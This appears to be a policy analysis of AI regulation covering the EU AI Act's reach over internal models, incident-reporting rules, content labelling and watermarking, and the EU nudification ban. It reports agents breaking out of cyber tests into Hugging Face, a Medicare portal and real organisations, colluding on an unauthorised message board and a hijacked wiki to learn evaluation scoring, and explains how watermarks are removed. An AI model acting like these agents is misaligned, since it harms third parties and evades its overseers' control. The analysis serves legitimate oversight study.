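The ratings also reflect the judgement of one analyst, Rost, who both devised and applied the framework. He acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably rate borderline cases differently, and he offers the patterns as hypotheses. Oversight looks weaker where the AI is more capable, but the institutions in those cases are also newer and have fewer powers, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. American regulation of medical devices received only one "strained" rating and none worse, although the devices are more complex than a sentencing program. This suggests that strong institutions can do much to offset the difficulty of overseeing complex systems.

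Rost's claim about adaptation is convincing for behaviour tests, but it doesn't apply equally to everything a developer could disclose. A model's good behaviour in a test doesn't change the records of what it did last month in a customer's network, whether the company ran the tests it promised, or whether it left a computer connected to the internet by mistake. An inspector with access to records of these things could learn a lot even about a model that recognises every test. An institutional remedy for the self-referential problem is to give someone outside the company both access and authority.

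### What outsiders have caught

Preparing for an outside review can uncover failures. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems. In August, while gathering records it had to hand over to METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, and those records revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these without finding anything else of similar or worse severity. Because Claude was looking for misconduct by Claude, there is also good reason for an outsider to check a sample.

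Reviewers have also found weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It assessed the version of 11 February and received a revised one on 3 March, about three weeks later, which is quick compared with an annual audit. METR expected the public version to resemble the revised one.

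For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Reviewing several companies can reveal that one has much weaker safeguards than the others, which an auditor who sees only one company might miss.

Outside testing also carries risks, since AISI's exercise exposed real people to Mythos 5. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that gives more evaluators access to dangerous models that lack safeguards should hold those evaluators to similar standards.

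Better access would help most with evidence that good behavior in a test can't improve, such as records of real use, reports of near misses and test results the company chose not to publish. But access alone isn't enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reports. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator check the first one's findings.

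The AI Office could also solve part of the redaction problem by asking for the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Officials and independent experts could then check METR's reasoning without publishing anything that would help Anthropic's competitors.

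## Unreleased models and incident reports

A developer's most capable model is often not yet available outside the company. According to Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites METR's estimate that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Most of the AI Act's duties for providers begin when they place a model on the market, so the Act may not cover internal use before release. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took a leading part in breaking into another company, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act applied to it.

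### The break-ins during tests

During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the company's agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated with OpenAI's agreement, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". The word "broadest" suggests that other models also took part.

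Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September, all from cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they entered real organisations' systems. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

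*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case at Google. A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test, and Google said the model had believed they were within the scope of the exercise.

### Where the AI Act begins

Pistillo examines the clauses that decide whether the Act covers internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released. The analysis starts with Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service, and to providers that place GPAI models on the market. Putting a system into service is therefore enough to bring its provider under the Act, but a model's provider is covered only if the model is placed on the market. This matters because the duties on severe risks in Article 55 apply to models.

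Internal systems are the easier case. The Act defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union". An American company that gives its engineers in Dublin a coding agent it doesn't offer to customers therefore seems to have put a system into service. Pistillo finds two other provisions that could apply. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, which could include the company's own staff there. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems run abroad if their output is used in the EU, for example when researchers in San Francisco send an agent's results to colleagues in Paris. But these provisions cover only the system, and the Act imposes few requirements on an ordinary coding agent.

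Pistillo makes two arguments about models. One relies on a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's general guide to product law takes commercial activity to mean providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a trader's own business. On these definitions, a company could place a model on the market by supplying it to itself. Pistillo doubts this argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves very little difference between that and putting into service.

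The other argument relies on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A bare model is of limited use to a company's researchers, so they have to give it tools, computing power and access to the company's code, which makes it part of a system. If Pistillo is right, the Act covers most of the general-purpose models that a company uses in the EU.

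The best textual reply is in the same recital. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential" to providing a product or service to others, so long as people's rights are unaffected. Pistillo mentions this exclusion only in a footnote, but it probably decides many cases. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* summarizes the European Commission's guidelines, under which a provider places a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An agent that books meeting rooms would stay outside the Act, but it is hard to call an agent inessential when it writes much of the code for a company's next chatbot.

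Recitals help courts interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. Pistillo relies on that rule to dismiss part of Recital 109, which seems to exempt any model that people use for scientific research. Recital 97 is easier to rely on because it explains a term in Article 2 without contradicting it. Still, a court might decide that legislators deliberately gave systems two triggers and models only one.

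### The two research exceptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is much narrower than a company might claim for a model it uses only for AI research. The word "sole" excludes a model with any second purpose, so a company that also planned to sell the model could not rely on the exemption. Recital 25 keeps other systems under the Act even if researchers use them, and it treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research.

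The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes the two by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research on a chemical takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to deceive people, in order to study deception, would be scientific research, while finding ways to get more computing power from a company's chips would be product research.

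Pistillo acknowledges the analogy's obvious limits. Science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Purpose doesn't cleanly separate the cases either, because a discovery about how models learn can end up in the next product. A company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research could probably describe at least some of that work as science.

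Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. It covers work on the model itself, unlike Article 2(6), which concerns research that uses the model. If a company tests a model in June and gives it to its European staff in July, then on Pistillo's reading the June tests are exempt but the Act applies from July, even if the public never gets access.

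The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather reliable data. Although what happened at Hugging Face resembles such testing, it may not meet the definition, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the laboratory.

| What the company does with an unreleased model | Does the Act cover it? |
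|---|---|
| Builds it into an agent that EU staff use to develop products | Probably, under Article 2(1)(a) and Recital 97 |
| Uses it only outside the EU and sends the results to EU staff | Perhaps, but Article 2(1)(c) mentions systems and not models |
| Trains and uses it solely to study how models fail | No, under Article 2(6) |
| Tests it before anyone puts it to work | No, under Article 2(8) |

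### Which reading fits the text

The text supports the broad reading for a model that a company has put into use in the EU and the narrow reading for one it has only tested. This distinction is uncomfortable because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so the exempt period may include some of the most dangerous moments in its development. The broad reading is also easy to avoid. It is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", and a company could deny its European employees access to its best model to keep it outside the Act.

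OpenAI's phrase "internal-only research model" doesn't settle whether Article 55 applied to the model in the Hugging Face case. If staff in the EU were already using the model for product development, Article 55 probably applied before the test began, and the exemption in Article 2(8) would not apply. If the company had only been testing the model, the exemption applies. If any of the other models involved was already on the EU market, Article 55 covered that one either way.

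The European Commission relies on a different argument, telling Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) describes the Commission's position the same way. This argument works well for a model that the provider later releases, and it fits the duty to notify the Commission of a model that will cross the compute threshold. It is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to model providers only when they place a model on the market.

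Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that a Commission official told Euronews the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

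Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on this. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, designed around the moment a company puts a product on the market.

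Scannell is more convincing about escapes. Article 2 is triggered by things companies do deliberately, such as supplying or using a system, and no clause extends the Act to an accident because of where its effects occur. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to amend the Act, since a leak is just as dangerous if the laboratory never planned to sell anything. But "very clearly" is too strong if the company was already using the model in its own work. The AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, and these cases may produce the first authoritative answer.

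### California covers internal use

SB 53 avoids most of this difficulty. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. A large frontier developer's framework must also cover "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

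California's law does not depend on whether a model has been "placed on the market", so it would cover OpenAI's research model if its training compute was above the threshold. But California received no mandatory report about the Hugging Face break-in, which did not count as a reportable incident.

### What a developer must report, and when

Article 55 requires a provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. The template states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

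Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks into a company's systems and only reads files may have caused none of these. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list and replaces "undue delay" with fixed reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

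| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
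| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

California's term "critical safety incident" covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
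- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It is also the closest to the Hugging Face case, in which agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages. But exchanging messages does not necessarily deceive the developer, and the behaviour would also have to show a greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. On 16 November, the state nevertheless sued OpenAI over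 the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

Fischer and Presta (2026) explain in *AI Goes Off Script* that New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition as California, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline is an improvement, but based on the evidence from 2026, it would not have applied to any reports.

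### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. Reuters had reported that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm.

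None of the Code's deadlines clearly fits. Nobody died, and an abandoned wiki is not critical infrastructure. The owner might claim property damage, but probably not serious damage. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches comes closest, because the agents occupied someone else's website. But the breach has to be serious, and the Code does not make clear whether 18,000 unwanted posts on an unused site would qualify.

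How an incident is categorised could determine whether a company has to report it before the public finds out. Suppose OpenAI had learned of the wiki on 25 August. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August, before the company's public confirmation on 5 September, while a fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on 9 September, after it. If the incident did not legally count as serious, there was no deadline, regardless of how many agents took part or how long they went unnoticed.

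News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI filed a report. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving one but would not say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that the company did not report the wiki. Both mention the Commission's warning that incident reporting is not a "tick-box" exercise, so one outlet may have misunderstood it. If the AI Office published a simple list of the reports it receives, with dates, outsiders could check such claims.

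### Incidents that came to light late

As with the wiki, outsiders brought to light an incident involving RubyGems, a public registry for software written in Ruby. OpenAI agents used the registry in May 2026. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Independent security researchers published their findings in September. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report. Since OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident, the most serious of its known incidents, Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

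OpenAI was also slow to tell the Australian government about a breach. An OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. The company has apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

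The timing suggests that about two months passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened only the month that followed, because OpenAI couldn't report a breach it hadn't found. The report might also have gone to the wrong government. The EU and California require developers to inform EU and Californian authorities, which would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

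Companies now disclose much more than they did in the spring. OpenAI announced a framework for faster reporting in September, and by 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public learned of them months later. Google waited nearly two months to disclose the Gemini incident, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The Act's Scientific Panel is concerned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

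### Would the next Hugging Face be reportable?

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but may not require developers to report future ones. Fischer and Presta are less sure that OpenAI had to report it. They point out that the attack arguably caused none of the Act's four kinds of harm, and that the European Commission's guidance, which does include cybersecurity breaches, isn't binding. OpenAI reported the incident anyway, so no court has had to decide whether it was obliged to.

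The second half is persuasive regardless of the answer to the first. The Commission's case depends on facts that could easily have been different. The agents could have broken into a company with no EU customers, a single unreleased model could have acted alone, or the agents could have been discovered before they changed or copied anything. None of these differences would make the agents' behaviour less worrying, but a developer's lawyers could use any of them to argue that there was nothing to report.

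GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the serious ones and suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The EU currently requires no outside investigation, so METR's work on Hugging Face depended on OpenAI's consent.

The obvious objection is the number of reports. Large developers run enormous numbers of agents, and when Anthropic searched its own logs, an automatic filter flagged 9.2 million records for closer inspection. If each of those counted as a near miss, the AI Office would learn very little from the reports. A narrower rule would require notice whenever a developer's model takes an unauthorised action on a computer the developer doesn't control, regardless of how much harm follows or whether the model is on the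 market. This would cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, the German wiki incident and Anthropic's four cases. The first notice could be a few lines long, with a full report only if the regulator asked for one.

A better definition would still not help when the developer misses an incident. GovAI therefore proposes that developers preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. These changes may matter more than a 72-hour deadline. A website owner who finds thousands of strange posts could then learn whose agents wrote them and report the incident without waiting for the developer to notice.

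## Labels, chatbot rules and banned outputs

Incident reports go to regulators, while other rules cover what ordinary users see, such as the notice at the start of a chat or the label on a faked video. Outsiders can check compliance with many of these rules, since anyone with a browser can see whether a chatbot identifies itself as an AI. But the rules on marking content depend on techniques that a determined person can often defeat.

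### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and give people a way to detect those marks. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

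Only the marking duty had a grace period. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, a month longer than the European Parliament had proposed in March.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. They do not bind courts but are fairly demanding. One clear notice at the start of a chat is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that talk to people in distress will probably need to repeat it. A sentence in the terms of service does not count as notice, nor does calling the chatbot an "assistant". An agent that emails a restaurant to book a table must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for.

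Companies can show they comply with the marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code, described on the European Commission's page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It is separate from the code for GPAI models. Independent experts finished it on 10 June, and more than 180 organisations had signed by early August, according to the Commission. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the final version drops some of the first draft's prescriptions but gives more detail on technical requirements. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. That is slow for this technology, but the guidelines also say providers should keep updating their marks as methods improve.

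### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known method for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model more likely to pick a green one. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can repeat the split and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

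If the two parts are equal, about 100 tokens in 200 tokens of human writing will be green, give or take 7. The probability that 140 would be green by chance is below one in a hundred million.

The same arithmetic shows why paraphrasing can defeat a watermark. If someone paraphrases the text until only 110 of the 200 tokens are green, about 9% of human texts would score at least as high, so the result proves very little. Short texts are hard to classify even without paraphrasing. Fourteen green tokens out of 20 is the same share as 140 out of 200, but it happens by chance about 6% of the time.

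Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether watermarks survive paraphrasing in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector could still identify it with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but it needed 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. A watermark could therefore be detected in a paraphrased essay but probably not in a paraphrased social media post.

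Image watermarks usually change the pixels by amounts too small to see. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attacked such marks by adding random noise to the images and having a generative model reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of one particularly tough type of watermark, while older attacks removed no more than 3%. The researchers thought that marks built into a picture's overall content, instead of its individual pixels, might hold up better. Watermarks may well have become stronger since 2023, but the models available for attacking them have improved too.

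Article 50 requires marks to be robust, which the European Commission takes to include resistance to deliberate attacks. But the requirement applies only as far as technically feasible, and providers need not adopt methods that are still experimental. A company could therefore comply with a watermark that a skilled attacker can remove. The duty to offer detection can also help attackers, who can keep editing an image until the public detector no longer flags it.

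### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is information about where a file came from, attached to the file itself. Under C2PA, an industry standard, the software that makes an image records how it made it and computes a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents. It then signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone has altered the image, the hash no longer matches it.

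This makes a record hard to forge, but removing it takes no skill. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and platforms often discard such data when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and it did so in the video's description.

The two methods complement each other, since a watermark can survive a screenshot and a signed record can carry much more information. But even together they can't show that an unmarked image is genuine, because it may come from an AI tool whose maker ignores the law, or someone may have removed the marks.

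### China's labelling rules

The *Washington Post* test points to a gap in Article 50. A platform that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer, so the guidelines merely encourage it to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, requires the largest ones to address the risks of deepfakes, but labelling is only one of the measures they may choose.

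China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, give platforms a direct duty. Companies that generate content must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, a visible one as well. Platforms must then check what users upload:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it does not, but the uploader declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated.
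- If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, or to supply tools for doing so. A user can ask for a file without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

China's approach deals better with lost labels, because platforms have to look for other signs when the metadata is missing. It also makes content easier to trace to its creator, which is a serious drawback in a country that punishes political speech. The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, state that marking should not involve processing information about the creator. The EU could copy the duty to check uploads without the record-keeping.

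### "Obvious" AI and "evident" satire

A provider does not have to disclose that a system is AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Desara Dushi, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that "obviousness" is vague. The final guidelines, published shortly before her comments appeared, narrow the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as a coding assistant sold only to professional developers. A provider can't rely on it for a chatbot open to the general public if children or other vulnerable people might not realise they are talking to an AI. As AI voices and avatars become more convincing, fewer systems should qualify for the exception, even without an amendment.

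Satire is a harder case for the labelling rules. Deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but deployers can make it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in a film's opening credits. If a work is partly informative, the ordinary labelling rule applies. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons expected, based on the May draft, that the EU's highest court would eventually have to decide whether the Commission had struck the right balance.

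Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, told Soares that satire stops being obvious when someone reposts it elsewhere. The guidelines largely confirm the problem. A satirist has to consider only the audience he or she could reasonably foresee. The person who reposts the clip is not a deployer, because he or she did not use the AI system, and the platform is not a deployer either. A fake speech by a minister could therefore start as a labelled joke on a comedy channel, lose its label and reach a million people without anyone breaching Article 50.

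Purely personal use is also exempt. McNamee warned that this could become an easy defence, citing a German sanctions case over videos from the Russian broadcaster RT. The court in that case had to consider whether unpaid publishers counted as "operators", and decided that they did.

### Does a label reduce persuasion?

Critics also argue that a label addresses the wrong problem. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface told Soares that AI can be persuasive even when people know they are talking to a chatbot, and that a label does not show whether the content is accurate.

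Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

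That is strong evidence against relying on labels to limit political persuasion, at least for short written arguments. People weren't necessarily being irrational, because a good argument for paying athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it.

A deepfake is different because it is presented as evidence. If a video of a politician taking a bribe is fake, viewers have no reason to believe anything it appears to show. But labels don't always stop even deepfakes from influencing viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even though they had read a warning and believed it.

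Labels are easier to justify by their other uses. Someone who learns that the "grandson" on the phone is a machine has good reason not to send money, whatever it says next. Platforms can use machine-readable marks to find thousands of copies of a fake, and researchers can use them to measure how much AI-made content is in circulation. These benefits justify the modest cost of Article 50, but they are no reason to treat it as protection against manipulation, which the Act's separate ban has to provide.

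### Companion chatbots and minors

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires more of companion chatbots than a notice that the user is talking to AI. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and it excludes customer service bots and some video game characters.

The operator must identify the chatbot as AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It can't let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. From July 2027, operators must report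 each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier, in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for suicidal users, but its three-hour reminders go to everyone. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The reminders are the weakest part of both laws. A teenager who opens an app six times a day for 40 minutes each time spends four hours with a chatbot and might never see the three-hour reminder. California's extra protections also depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives a company a reason not to ask. The suicide protocols are more promising because they apply to what the chatbot does when a user is in danger. But a protocol can work badly, and the number of referrals won't show how many users in crisis the chatbot missed.

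The EU has no equivalent statute for companion chatbots. The European Commission's guidelines recommend periodic reminders for them, but Article 50 doesn't require a provider to do anything when a user mentions suicide.

### Eleven months to ban "nudification" apps

The EU decided that a label was not enough for the output of "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, mostly of women and girls. Such images became a public scandal around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.

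| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, without a ban |
| January 2026 | The Grok scandal peaks, and about 50 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| March 2026 | The Parliament adds a ban to its version of the Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | The Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
| 8 July 2026 | The Omnibus becomes law |
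| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The EU took about six months to go from the scandal to a signed law and another five to apply it. That is very fast for EU legislation, and it owed a lot to luck, because the Omnibus, which mainly postponed other duties, was already before the Parliament. Michael McNamara, one of the members responsible for the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and the Omnibus was an opportunity to fill it. If the scandal had come a year later, the Commission would probably have needed a new proposal.

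Authorities first acted faster under older laws. They opened investigations into X almost immediately under the DSA and data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. But those laws mainly address how a platform handles content and personal data, while the new ban applies to the tool itself.

### What general image models must do

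According to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026), the ban covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban applies to tools built to make such material, to deployers who use a system to make it, and to systems sold without reasonable safety measures. The last category extends the ban to general image generators.

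Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. But a provider can't determine from an uploaded photograph whether the woman in it has consented to being undressed. The simplest solution is to refuse all requests to undress people in photographs. This would block some lawful, consensual images, but that seems an acceptable loss.

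While legislators were negotiating, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when a user tricks the system. The final text largely allows for this, since it requires only adequate safeguards. But nobody knows yet how often a filter can fail before it stops being adequate. The European Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the ban began to apply, and they are open for comment until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

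### Moving to another provider

An app adds little to the image model it runs on, so its owner can switch to another model if the company behind the first one cuts it off. If authorities block the app, its users can go to another site. The Next Web reports that the non-profit AI Forensics audited tools hosted on Hugging Face and found that only 3% moderated their own output. Hugging Face's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual images, but the lead researcher said most of the tools the group tested could make them.

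Someone who publishes a hosted image tool without safeguards could well be its provider under the Act, even if the tool isn't advertised for making nude images. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to present this as a gap in the law because the ban is aimed at apps. Enforcement is the harder problem, since the publisher may be anonymous or far outside the EU. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, there may be no provider left who can add a safeguard.

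The dedicated sites have not disappeared either. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) describes an analysis for Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten largest still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in total in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. A count on the ban's first day can't show how well authorities will enforce it, but it does show that most of these sites stayed online despite the threat of fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

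On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. This may be its most useful step so far. Operators can quickly move a site to a new address, but they still need customers to find it, and the EU can enforce its rules against the few large companies that control search results and app stores.

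## Government approval before release in China

When the EU's ban on "nudification" apps took effect, most of the largest sites already had millions of visitors. China tries to act earlier by requiring a company to put a chatbot or image generator through a government check before offering it to the Chinese public. The EU and the American states ask developers for notices and documents but don't make them wait for permission.

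### Which services must file

The requirement comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. The measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public.

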